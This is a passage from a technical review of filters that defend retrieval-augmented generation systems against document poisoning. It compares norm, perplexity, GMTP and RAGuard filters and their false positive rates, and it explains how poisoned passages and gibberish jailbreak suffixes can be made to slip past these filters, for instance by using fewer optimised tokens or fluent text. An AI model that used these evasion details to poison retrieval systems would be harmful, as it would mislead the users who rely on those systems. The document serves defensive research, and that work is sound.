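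The filter still removed relevant documents. With no attack, it lowered nDCG@10 from 0.418 to 0.391 (6%) on Natural Questions and from 0.261 to 0.232 (11%) on HotpotQA. Under PoisonedRAG, nDCG@10 was lower with the filter than without it in all three collections. On HotpotQA, for example, it was 0.149 with no defence and 0.130 with the filter.

The effect of filtering on MS MARCO scores is unclear. Kim and colleagues report the same unfiltered score, 0.171, in every comparison, but a filtered score of 0.192 in the PoisonedRAG comparison and 0.153 in the others. Adding the trigger "iPhone" to the questions changed the unfiltered score with Contriever, but all of the reported DPR baselines are identical with and without the trigger. The researchers may have measured each DPR baseline only once, on the questions with the trigger, and reused it.

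Kim and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to DPR's separate encoders for questions and documents. A badly chosen threshold could also explain it, but a lower one would probably not help. Almost all the poisoned documents had norms below 13, while enough relevant documents had norms above 13 that removing them noticeably reduced the score. A lower threshold would therefore reach the poisoned documents only after removing even more clean ones.

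### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter's results were nearly the opposite. The nDCG@10 figures below for DPR are those reported with the trigger attacks, because the baselines are in doubt.

| Retriever | Collection | nDCG@10, no filter | nDCG@10, perplexity filter | PoisonedRAG removed | AdvDecoding removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.494 | 99.8% | 86.7% |
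| Contriever | HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.602 | 100% | 66.5% |
| Contriever | MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.505 | 99.9% | 2.1% |
| DPR | Natural Questions | 0.418 | 0.417 | 99.6% | 54.8% |
| DPR | HotpotQA | 0.261 | 0.258 | 100% | 61.7% |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 0.171 | 0.170 | 99.6% | 21.0% |

The filter also removed every Phantom document. The largest measured drop in score was 0.011 (about 2%), for Contriever on MS MARCO with the trigger in the questions. On Natural Questions the score rose slightly, presumably because the filter removed a few irrelevant documents that ranked above relevant ones. Changes this small can come from two or three of the 200 questions.

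Earlier in the same paper, Kim and colleagues warn, citing PoisonedRAG, that filtering by perplexity or norm risks removing relevant documents. Their own measurements support the warning for norms but barely for perplexity. The remaining objection to the perplexity filter is that it misses fluent poisoned documents, which the last column of the table confirms.

Those percentages are less informative than they look because AdvDecoding planted only five documents. A document's perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so the filter removes each of the five from every list or from none. At the 86.7% rate, the filter removed about 176 of the 203 poisoned appearances, which could have come from as few as one or two documents. The 2.1% rate on MS MARCO is two appearances out of 94. The range from 2% to 87% shows that the filter is unreliable against this attack, but five documents are too few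 to show which retrievers or collections make the attack easier to catch.

The norm filter caught nearly all AdvDecoding documents with Contriever, so an operator could run both filters. Together they would remove at least roughly as many relevant documents as the norm filter alone. With DPR, adding the norm filter to the perplexity filter would catch few additional poisoned documents and lose more relevant ones.

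### GMTP, which often costs more

The paper mainly proposed a different filter, GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability). GMTP scores only the tokens that contributed most to the document's retrieval, whereas a perplexity filter averages over the whole text. To find these tokens, it measures how strongly the similarity score responds to each token (the gradient) and keeps up to ten with the largest gradients. It then hides them one at a time and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate the probability of the original token. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP removes the document if this score is below a tenth of the average for documents known to be relevant to a sample of training questions.

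For Contriever on Natural Questions, the average GMTP score used to set the threshold was 0.249, so the threshold was about 0.025. Clean and relevant documents averaged between 0.14 and 0.34 across the experiments, and poisoned ones never averaged more than 0.006. This gap was wide enough to catch AdvDecoding as well, with a filtering rate of at least 96.7%. Five awkward tokens hardly change the perplexity of a 170-token document but are enough to give it a very low GMTP score.

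Relevant documents also contain tokens that are hard to guess, such as names and numbers, and these are often the tokens that match the question. With Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG@10 much more than the perplexity filter did:

| Collection | nDCG@10, no filter | nDCG@10, perplexity filter | nDCG@10, GMTP | Correct answers, no filter | Correct answers, GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
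| Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.452 | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.602 | 0.519 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.386 | 71.0% | 59.5% |

On MS MARCO, GMTP lowered the score by 25%, more than the norm filter did. Its apparent improvement with DPR on Natural Questions, from 0.418 to 0.478, probably comes from the reused baseline. On the questions with the trigger, where the comparison seems fair, GMTP lowered the score to 0.389.

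The last two columns give some idea of how a fall in nDCG@10 affects users. Llama 2 generated the answers, and GPT-4o judged whether they were correct. On MS MARCO, a fall of 0.129 in nDCG@10 came with 23 fewer correct answers out of 200, while on HotpotQA a fall of 0.085 came with five more correct answers. Losing a relevant document doesn't always change whether the answer is correct, because a language model may draw the answer from its training or another retrieved document, or may fail to use the relevant document even when it is there. Kim and colleagues didn't test answers with the perplexity and norm filters, so their experiment doesn't show how the norm filter's 37% loss on HotpotQA would have affected the number of correct answers.

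The paper reports false positive rates only for GMTP. With no attack, these ranged from 3.9% to 5.1%, which the authors consider low. The highest rate was on MS MARCO. The paper doesn't state which retriever that rate applies to, but if it was Contriever, GMTP removed about 102 of the 2,000 documents retrieved. By the same reasoning as before, a fall of 0.129 in nDCG@10 means that at least 26 of the 200 questions lost a relevant document. Most of the top ten documents for any question in this collection are irrelevant, yet at least a quarter of those removed would have been relevant, which an operator could not tell from the 5.1% rate alone.

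Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test GMTP on naturally written misinformation with no optimised tokens. They came close by reducing the number of optimised tokens in PoisonedRAG to one. With DPR, GMTP then removed between 50% and 70% of the retrieved poisoned documents.

### Why PoisonedRAG was easy to catch this time

The perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the PoisonedRAG documents here, but Zou and colleagues' published ROC curves suggested that it couldn't separate their poisoned documents from clean text. The two teams used the name PoisonedRAG for rather different documents.

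Zou and colleagues put the question in front of the false statement, either intact (the black-box version) or with some tokens swapped. Kim and colleagues started from 30 blank tokens and filled them by gradient search, which produced gibberish. They didn't test the black-box version.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the false statement has 40 tokens and a perplexity of 30 on its own. Adding a ten-token question with a perplexity of 50 gives a total of

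(50¹⁰ × 30⁴⁰)^(1/50) ≈ 33

which is far below the threshold of 200. Adding 30 tokens of gibberish with an average probability of 1 in 10,000 gives

(10,000³⁰ × 30⁴⁰)^(1/70) ≈ 360

and the filter removes the document.

If an attacker used ten optimised tokens instead of 30, the same calculation gives a perplexity of about 96, and the document would pass. This wouldn't weaken the attack much. When Kim and colleagues cut the number of optimised tokens to ten, poisoned appearances in DPR's top ten fell from 773 to 678 on Natural Questions, from 903 to 833 on HotpotQA and from 773 to 693 on MS MARCO. GMTP still removed almost all of these shorter versions, but they didn't run the perplexity filter on them. The perplexity filter's 99.6% may therefore depend on the attacker using three times as many optimised tokens as necessary.

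### Gradient-optimised poison that looks more normal than clean text

A perplexity filter can also fail against gradient-optimised poison if the rest of the document is ordinary text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) compares its two proposed defences with a GPT-2 perplexity baseline. RAGPart embeds pieces of each document separately and averages the embeddings, while RAGMask looks for tokens whose removal sharply lowers a document's similarity to the question.

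In their attacks, the attacker takes irrelevant documents from the collection and adds something to make the retriever return them. The gradient-based version adds optimised tokens in one part of the document or scatters them throughout. These are the average perplexities by retriever, for Natural Questions and for FiQA, a set of financial questions:

| Retriever | Natural Questions, one place | Natural Questions, scattered | FiQA, one place | FiQA, scattered |
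|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 274 | 631 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 466 | 1,095 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 86 | 252 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 | 113 | 303 |

Clean documents had an average perplexity of 143. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering works against gradient-based attacks, and it mostly should for Contriever and ANCE. But when the attack tokens were kept together, the poisoned documents for Multilingual E5 had a lower average perplexity than clean text in both collections, as did those for GTE Large on FiQA. In all three cases, a threshold of 200 would let through a poisoned document of average perplexity. Scattering the tokens roughly doubled or tripled the perplexity, probably because each token also makes the normal words after it harder to predict. An attacker who has a choice would therefore keep them together.

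The fluent attacks had even lower perplexity under GPT-2. Documents with the question added averaged 119 on Natural Questions and 100 on FiQA. Documents paraphrased by a language model trained to make the retriever return them averaged 74 and 53. Both kinds of poisoned document had lower average perplexity than the clean documents, so a filter that removed the average poisoned document would also remove the average clean one.

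These are averages, reported without a threshold, miss rate or false positive rate. The average for clean text is also hard to interpret. It is 143 for both collections, though one consists of Wikipedia passages and the other of financial posts, so perhaps one value is a copy or the researchers pooled the two. It is also five times the 28.4 that Qian measured with GPT-2 on Natural Questions. A few extreme documents could explain the difference. For example, if 99 documents score 30 and one scores 11,330, the average is 143, but a threshold of 200 would remove only one document. That would be consistent with the small losses that Kim and colleagues saw at 200, even though 143 seems close to that threshold.

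### Low false positive rates without a threshold

The May 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes the false positive rates missing from these two papers. It covers both filters, thirteen attacks and fifteen datasets. Five of the datasets are standard question sets, and the other ten are versions of them with extra documents that contain the correct answer.

Both filters had false positive rates close to zero and never above 7%, but they missed most of the PoisonedRAG text on the standard sets. This is expected because the black-box documents read normally and the system retrieved by cosine similarity, which gave attackers no reason to produce long vectors.

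Zhang and colleagues don't give their thresholds, which makes their low false positive rates less impressive, since a very high threshold would also produce them. A lower threshold might have caught more poisoned documents, but the benchmark doesn't show how many clean documents it would also have removed. Kim and colleagues give thresholds but no false positive rates for these two filters. Some of the benchmark's entries also contradict each other, including the perplexity results for three of the attacks in one table, so individual values may be unreliable. The general result is easier to trust because the system's answers barely changed when either filter was on.

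The extra correct documents reduced the attack's success rate far more than the filters did. On the original Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62% of the targeted questions. Its success rate fell to 11% with a moderate number of added documents that contained the right answer, and to 3% with a larger number. On HotpotQA, it fell from 81% to 20% and then to 5%. Part of the reason is that correct documents compete with the poison for places in the prompt. A norm filter that removes relevant documents, as the one on Contriever did, therefore makes it easier for any poison that gets past the filter to reach the prompt.

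## Which clean texts language models find improbable

With a threshold of 200, the perplexity filter that Kim and colleagues tested removed very few relevant documents. But their figures are averages, so we can't tell from them whether the filter makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of a perplexity filter's errors by document type in a retrieval collection, at least in 2025 or 2026.

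The closest evidence on which clean texts get flagged is an overall count in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026). They scored 120 harmless web pages with GPT-2, set the threshold at the 99th percentile (45.63) and applied it to pages retrieved for other queries. The filter flagged 252 of 5,544 harmless pages, or 4.55% instead of the intended 1%. That count includes each page seven times, once for each attack they tested, so the filter flagged about 36 of 792 distinct pages. We don't know what was on those pages. The higher rate isn't surprising, because the 99th percentile of 120 scores depends on the two highest.

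Clean text can also be more improbable than poisoned text. *Someone Hid It* (2026) reports that, in collections of about 50,000 documents, no attacked document had a higher perplexity than the clean document with the highest perplexity.

The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from people who used perplexity to clean training data, detect machine-written text or screen users' prompts.

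### Short texts

Suppose a language model gives every ordinary token a probability of 0.2 and a rare name a probability of 0.00001. A text of ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 5, whatever its length. With one rare name, the perplexity of a 10-token text is

(0.2⁹ × 0.00001)^(−1/10) ≈ 13.5

and that of a 100-token text is

(0.2⁹⁹ × 0.00001)^(−1/100) ≈ 5.5

Longer texts usually contain more names, but a perplexity filter still removes a larger share of short texts if names are equally common in both. Suppose one token in 100 is a rare name. About 10% of 10-token texts then contain at least one, and a perplexity threshold of 10 removes all of those. A 100-token text would need seven rare names to exceed the threshold, which almost never happens. The average log perplexity is the same for both lengths, but it varies more among short texts, so more of them exceed the threshold.

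Short texts also give the model less context, which can raise their perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored two sentences about the emperor Nero with a large version of GPT-2. The first, with 17 tokens, had a perplexity of 77.3, and the second, with 10, had 187.9. Joined, they scored 60.6, lower than either alone. If context made no difference, the joined text would have scored about 107. By the same arithmetic, the second sentence's perplexity fell to about 40 when it followed the first.

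They then scored 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured. Most texts of under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Some of the short texts are probably section headings, which this dataset stores on separate lines, so the effect on short passages of real prose may be smaller. But *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) also found that datasets with longer texts on average had lower average perplexity.

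Small errors also affect perplexity more in short texts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 200 would keep only the first. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that deleting just the final punctuation mark from each Wikipedia text raised average perplexity from 169 to 280.

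How much length matters in a RAG system depends on how the operator splits the documents. In the Natural Questions collection that Kumar and Sahaym used, a passage at the 95th percentile of length is 24 times as long as one at the 5th. Their collection of contracts has no such spread because every piece is 150 words long. Splitting documents into equal pieces should remove most of the length effect, but it doesn't help with documents that are already short, such as FAQ entries.

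### Web pages unlike Wikipedia

Developers of language models have long used perplexity to pick out well-written web pages for training. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They used these models to score a snapshot of the web and divided each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity.

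The scores tracked quality. Journalism tended to fall in the most predictable third, while keyword lists had high perplexity. English word embeddings trained on the most predictable third scored 77.9% on a word-analogy test, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the least predictable third. However, the least predictable third also contained valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forum posts. Wenzek and colleagues decided not to remove any text based on its score because some of the least predictable text might be useful.

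*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) later measured which pages such a filter would remove. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators, used those descriptions to sort the sites by topic, and scored a random page from each site. One of their ten filters was a CCNet-style 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia. They simulated removing the 10% of pages with the worst scores and, separately, keeping only the 10% with the best.

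The perplexity filter removed 24% of pages from women's fashion sites, 23% from online stores, 21% from sites about equipment and 20% from sites about furniture and jewellery, whereas random removal would have taken 10% of every topic. Legal sites had 24% of their pages score in the top tenth, and universities and research sites had 20%. The researchers read a sample from the topics that filters removed most and found that low-scoring pages listed product names or specifications, and many had probably relied on pictures.

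The same study found no sign that longer pages got better perplexity scores, although they did get better scores from the other model-based filters. This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because a 5-gram model uses at most four tokens of context and so gains almost nothing from a longer page. Scores also vary more for short texts, but that needn't change their average.

The topic figures apply only partly here. GPT-2 was trained on a wider range of writing than Wikipedia, so it may rate a shop's page as less improbable. A threshold that removes a tenth of all pages is also much stricter than the threshold of 200 that Kim and colleagues used. But a list of part numbers is hard for any language model to predict, and a retailer's system for answering customers' questions depends on such pages. The problem is probably smaller for a law firm.

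*CleanBase* (2026) reports that wrongly removing clean documents may do negligible harm if others in the collection contain the same information. Such overlap is likely for a famous event that many articles describe, and less likely for a specification or a forum thread about a rare fault, which may be the only source of its information.

Some developers now filter training data by perplexity, and others do not. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists language detection, repetition rules and removal of duplicates among the cleaning steps for FineWeb, a large web corpus, but no perplexity filter. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose developers did use perplexity to filter its training data. They found that documents scoring above 30 under a small Qwen model were often noisy.

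### Code, scans, dialects and other languages

Few measurements exist for code and formulas. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks hidden in emails, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity and cause many false positives, but it gives no rate for any of them. There is equally little evidence on tables, and the product specifications in the web study are probably the closest match. A table that loses its layout during text extraction becomes a string of names and numbers with few sentences around them.

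Language models can also find scanned documents improbable, because optical character recognition (OCR) turns some words into nonsense. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes how the developers of Lucie, a French-English language model, used CCNet's models to remove badly scanned documents from its training data. They inspected each collection and chose a perplexity threshold by hand: 2,310 for American Stories (old newspapers), 1,500 for Eurovoc (European Union documents) and 930 for HAL (French research papers). The right threshold can therefore differ widely between collections, though these numbers aren't comparable with GPT-2's. Applying HAL's threshold to the newspapers would have removed every document between 930 and 2,310, a range in which the developers had not seen many scanning errors.

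The choice of scoring model matters most for languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, performed worse on multilingual text when GPT-2 replaced a more broadly trained model. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training, which makes its probabilities for other languages weaker and less stable. A filter built on GPT-2 could therefore remove clean documents because they are in Polish or Hindi.

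Perplexity thresholds may need to differ between languages, even when each language has its own model. CCNet's English model was trained on 534 million units of text and its Gujarati model on only 12 million, and the spread of scores differed greatly between languages. Wenzek and colleagues suspected that this was due to the size of each Wikipedia rather than the quality of the web pages, so they set the thresholds separately for each language.

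A filter can instead be fitted to the collection it cleans. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces perplexity with token frequencies counted in the corpus being cleaned, and removes documents whose tokens are unusually rare or unusually common on average. When Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus was added, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise, but it began to accept Chinese as the share grew. A fixed GPT-2 filter can't adapt in this way. The result suggests that even a fitted filter might remove foreign-language documents when they are a small minority of the collection, though token counts only approximate perplexity. When each method flagged 10% of a sample, average token frequency flagged nearly half of the documents that perplexity did.

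Dialect spellings are rare in most training text, so they probably raise perplexity, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Two related findings concern classifiers trained to recognise approved sources, rather than perplexity filters. A 2025 review, *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities*, repeats a finding that quality filters may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that the filter used for GPT-3's training data favoured writing from wealthy, urban and educated areas, although such factors explained little of the variation in scores. Classifiers and perplexity filters can disagree even when both learn from Wikipedia. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.38 across the 50 topics in the web study by Lucy and colleagues.

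### Ordinary prompts that fail a perplexity check

The clearest false positive rates come from filters on chatbot prompts. Attackers can append gibberish to a harmful request to stop the model refusing it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to detect it by perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with no gibberish attached.

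They also tested a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into pieces of ten tokens and flags it if any piece is too improbable. Both filters caught essentially all the gibberish. The researchers then ran them on normal instructions from a set called AlpacaEval, using five chat models to compute perplexity:

| Scoring model | Normal prompts flagged, whole prompt | Normal prompts flagged, ten-token windows |
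|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues summarise this as about one prompt in ten, which is closer to the windowed average, and call dropping that many untenable. They don't describe the prompts that failed the filter. One likely cause is that the threshold came from a narrow set of plainly worded commands. Normal instructions are more varied, so some will be more improbable than anything in that set.

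Scoring by window also reverses the effect of length, making long clean texts more likely to be removed than short ones. In the earlier example with one rare name per 100 tokens, any ten-token window containing a name scores at least 13.5. A 100-token text has ten windows and a 63% chance of containing a name, so a windowed filter with a threshold of 10 would remove most of the long texts and still only 10% of the short ones. An operator who switched to windows to catch a short burst of gibberish in a long document would need a much higher threshold to avoid removing these clean texts.

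The rates at which perplexity filters remove clean prompts probably overstate how much clean text they would remove from a collection of edited passages. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports perplexities for more than 20,000 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. The median was 126, and one in ten scored above 884. Under GPT-2, 99% of MS MARCO's web passages scored below 220. Different models may have produced the two sets of scores, but the gap is large. Prompts are a better guide to collections of support tickets or chat logs, which people write in much the same way.

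Jain and colleagues were more hopeful about catching attacks, because attackers who tried to lower the perplexity of their gibberish usually made it ineffective. In the later study of Gemini's defences, perplexity worked extremely well against one attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against another that wrote readable text.

### Non-native writers and the opposite mistake

Research on perplexity seems at first to suggest that these filters would also remove documents by non-native English writers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors of machine-written text on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of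 the eighth-graders' essays. All seven misclassified the same 18 TOEFL essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the lead author's thesis, repeats the main figures.

However, these detectors flag text that is too predictable. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the detectors' average error rate fell to 12%. Among 1,574 machine-learning papers, abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries also had slightly but significantly lower perplexity.

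A filter that removes improbable documents should therefore remove these writers' texts less often than those of native speakers with a large vocabulary. This applies to exam essays and academic abstracts, which people write carefully. A hurried forum post with spelling mistakes could easily be rated improbable, as the film review with one extra letter was.

### Poison that is more predictable than clean text

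The detectors rely on the fact that language models usually write text with lower perplexity than people do, because the models choose probable words. When models write the poison and people write the clean documents, a perplexity filter can remove a larger share of the clean documents than of the poison.

Li, Shao and colleagues tested attack documents that were real web pages, rewritten to make a search engine's language model more likely to cite them, without adding false statements. GPT-2 flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 4.55% of the harmless ones, so deleting the same number of pages at random would, on average, have removed more attack pages. Filtering cut the number of attack pages in the top five results only from 345 to 341, partly because four moved up to replace flagged pages.

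*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexity of clean passages and of poisoned passages from an attack called DEJA. On Natural Questions, the clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while the poisoned ones had a mean of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). Almost all the very high scores must therefore have come from clean passages.

On HotpotQA the averages were nearly equal (13.3 and 13.1), but the AUROC was 0.76, so the typical poisoned passage was apparently somewhat less predictable than the typical clean one. A few very improbable clean passages presumably raised the clean average. On FiQA's financial questions, the poison was more fluent than the clean text, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of it. According to the paper, removing documents with unusually low perplexity instead would penalise the most reliable clean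 passages.

### Retrievers that rank predictable text higher

Improbable documents can be at a disadvantage before any filter runs. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, ICLR 2025) investigated why dense retrievers often rank a machine-written version of a document above the human original.

Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. The rewrites kept nearly the same meaning but differed in perplexity, which they measured with BERT. Average relevance scores from the retriever ANCE fell as average perplexity rose, and the correlation was stronger than −0.8 in each of three collections.

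The study used a two-stage regression to separate the effect of perplexity from that of subject matter. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a person or a model wrote it. The second estimates β₂, the slope of the retriever's score against that predicted perplexity. A negative β₂ means that the retriever gives lower scores to less predictable text. Across six retrievers and three collections, β₂ was negative in 16 of the 18 cases and statistically significant in 10. It was significant in only one of the six cases for SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, and for the retriever Contriever in only one of the three collections.

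The regression isolates the effect of perplexity only if a machine rewrite changes the score through perplexity alone. That is doubtful, because a rewrite may also be better organised or use words closer to the question's. This objection applies less to the temperature experiment, which compares only rewrites, but temperature may also affect more than perplexity. The bias towards machine-written text is well supported, but perplexity is a plausible and not fully proven cause.

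These retrievers start as language models trained to fill in hidden words and are then trained to match questions with documents. For a simplified retriever, Wang, Dai and colleagues proved that the gradients of the two training objectives have the same sign in every entry of the document's representation. A change that makes the words easier to predict therefore also tends to raise the relevance score. The proof assumes that the vectors for a question and its relevant document point in exactly the same direction, which is only roughly true of real retrievers.

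Their proposed correction, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), subtracts the estimated effect from each score:

corrected score = original score − β₂ × perplexity

Because β₂ is negative, less predictable documents gain more from the correction. Suppose β₂ is −0.5, a human-written document scores 10.0 with a perplexity of 4, and its machine rewrite scores 10.5 with a perplexity of 2. The corrected scores are 12.0 and 11.5, so the human version now ranks first.

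They estimated β₂ from 128 examples from DL19, a set of web searches, and applied it to all three collections. Bias in the table is the relative difference in nDCG@3 between human-written and machine-written documents, in percent. Negative values mean the machine-written documents rank higher.

| Retriever | Collection | Bias before | Bias after | nDCG@3 before | nDCG@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
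| Contriever | DL19 (web) | −21.9 | −5.3 | 0.726 | 0.738 |
| Contriever | TREC-COVID (medical) | −62.3 | −31.3 | 0.632 | 0.614 |
| Contriever | SCIDOCS (scientific) | −7.0 | 1.6 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| ANCE | DL19 (web) | −21.0 | 35.0 | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| ANCE | TREC-COVID (medical) | −33.6 | −1.9 | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| ANCE | SCIDOCS (scientific) | −1.6 | 26.3 | 0.127 | 0.123 |

The correction reduced Contriever's bias in all three collections with little loss of ranking quality. For ANCE, it overcorrected in two of them, and on SCIDOCS it replaced a negligible bias with a large one in the opposite direction. Ranking quality fell most for a retriever based on plain BERT, whose nDCG@3 on TREC-COVID dropped from 0.537 to 0.459.

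Wang, Dai and colleagues tested CDC on human documents and machine rewrites, not on poisoned documents. In a poisoned collection it could help an attacker, because the bonus grows with perplexity, so gradient-optimised gibberish would receive the largest one. With the example's β₂ of −0.5, a passage with a perplexity of 1,000 would gain 500 points. An operator using CDC would have to remove the gibberish first or cap the bonus.

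## Thresholds set from clean documents: the RAGuard filter

Kim and colleagues used a perplexity threshold of 200 for every collection. An operator can instead score a sample of clean documents and set the threshold at a percentile of their scores. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter should remove about 1% of other clean documents of the same kind. The operator chooses the false positive rate, and the threshold then depends on the collection and the scoring model. Under GPT-2, the 99th percentile was about 220 for MS MARCO and 45.63 for the web pages that Li and colleagues sampled, so a threshold of 200 would be far looser for the web pages than for MS MARCO.

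*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), a study of instructions hidden in text that a language model processes, proposed this method because earlier work had no principled way to choose a perplexity threshold. For each of seven tasks, the researchers set a threshold that at most 1% of 100 clean texts exceeded. On other clean texts, the false positive rate averaged 1.6% and ranged from 0% to 3%. That average is about what one would expect, because a threshold that only one of 100 texts exceeds lies between the two highest scores, so a new text has a 1% to 2% chance of exceeding it.

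The percentile controls only the false positive rate. In the same tests, the filter missed 77% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the task, because the text with hidden instructions was still fluent.

### What a 1% false positive rate removes

When the filter runs at indexing, a 1% false positive rate removes about 26,800 of the 2,681,468 clean passages in Natural Questions. Even if the filter also catches all 500 poisoned passages in a typical experiment, under 2% of what it removes is poison. The false positive rate would have to be about one in 5,400 for poison to make up half of the removed passages. A sample of 1,000 clean passages is too small to find a threshold with that rate, because probably none of them would score above it.

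The filter removes fewer clean documents for each poisoned one if it runs after retrieval. With ten clean documents per question, a 1% false-positive rate removes an average of one clean document for every ten questions. Suppose one question in 100 is under attack, five of its ten documents are poisoned, and the filter catches all five. Over 100 questions, it removes five poisoned documents and about ten clean ones, so about a third of the documents it removes are poisoned.

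This calculation assumes that retrieved documents have the same scores, on average, as the whole collection. Wang and colleagues found that many retrievers favour predictable text. With such retrievers, a perplexity filter would remove fewer retrieved documents than intended. An operator can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold from clean documents retrieved for other questions, as Kumar and Sahaym did, but this usually gives a smaller sample.

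### How RAGuard filters documents

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, used percentile thresholds in a filter they named RAGuard. Kumar and Sahaym list two other works with the same name, a benchmark and a defence that examines the system's answers. Qian's experiments used a "RAGuard-style" detector that was a trained classifier, so their results do not test the Cheng et al. filter, which needs no training.

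The filter works as follows, with the authors' default settings:

1. The system retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, so that five poisoned passages can't fill the whole list.
2. It splits each passage into two parts, either roughly in half or at a punctuation mark. GPT-2 scores each part by the logarithm of its perplexity.
3. It subtracts the second part's score from the first part's. The passage fails if the difference is in the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of the reference scores.
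4. It takes the higher of the two scores. The passage fails if this is in the highest 2.5%.
5. It measures how similar the passage's embedding is to the question's. The passage fails if the similarity is in the highest 2.5%.
6. It removes every passage that fails any test and gives the language model the best five of those left. If none are left, it retrieves a larger set, such as 30.

The reference scores come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the collection. The operator doesn't have to check that they are clean, because with 500 poisoned passages in Natural Questions, there is an 83% chance that the sample contains none, and one or two would hardly move a threshold. The sample is large enough to set a rough threshold, but one meant to cut off 2.5% of passages could easily cut off anywhere from 1.6% to 3.5% by chance.

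Cheng and colleagues write that the 2.5% setting limits false positives on the difference test to 2.5%, but that test removes passages at both ends, so its intended false-positive rate is 5%. The intended rate for all three tests together is at most 10%, as Kumar and Sahaym also calculate, or 9.7% if the tests are independent.

False positives can add up quickly when a filter tests many parts of a document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the chance of flagging a clean document as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of parts tested and p is the false positive rate for each part. If p is 1%, a filter that tests all 402 overlapping windows of a 2,000-word document would flag 98% of clean documents of that length. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in step 4 by comparing the higher of each passage's two scores with the higher scores of the sampled passages, so the threshold already accounts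 for testing each passage twice.

The similarity test can't work as the paper describes it. In Natural Questions, about 67,000 passages are in the top 2.5% by similarity to any given question, and the retriever returns the 15 most similar. A threshold based on randomly sampled passages would therefore remove all 15. The reported false positive rates are far lower, so this threshold must have been set in some other way, perhaps from passages that match their questions.

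### Why compare two parts of a passage

Suppose a poisoned passage has 30 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 600, then 30 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 30. The perplexity of the whole passage is √(600 × 30), or about 134, so a filter with a threshold of 200 would keep it. A clean forum post might have a perplexity of 134 throughout, and no threshold on whole-passage perplexity can keep that post and remove the poisoned passage. The two halves of the poisoned passage, however, have log-perplexities of 6.4 and 3.4, a difference of 3.0, while the difference between the halves of the post is close to zero.

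If both parts are gibberish, the difference may be small too, so the filter also checks the higher score. Neither perplexity test helps much against fluent poison. In the earlier example of a ten-token question followed by a 40-token false statement, the two halves have perplexities of about 37 and 30, an unremarkable difference. Only the similarity test is likely to catch this passage, because the passage contains the question. That test might also remove a clean FAQ entry that repeats the user's question and then answers it.

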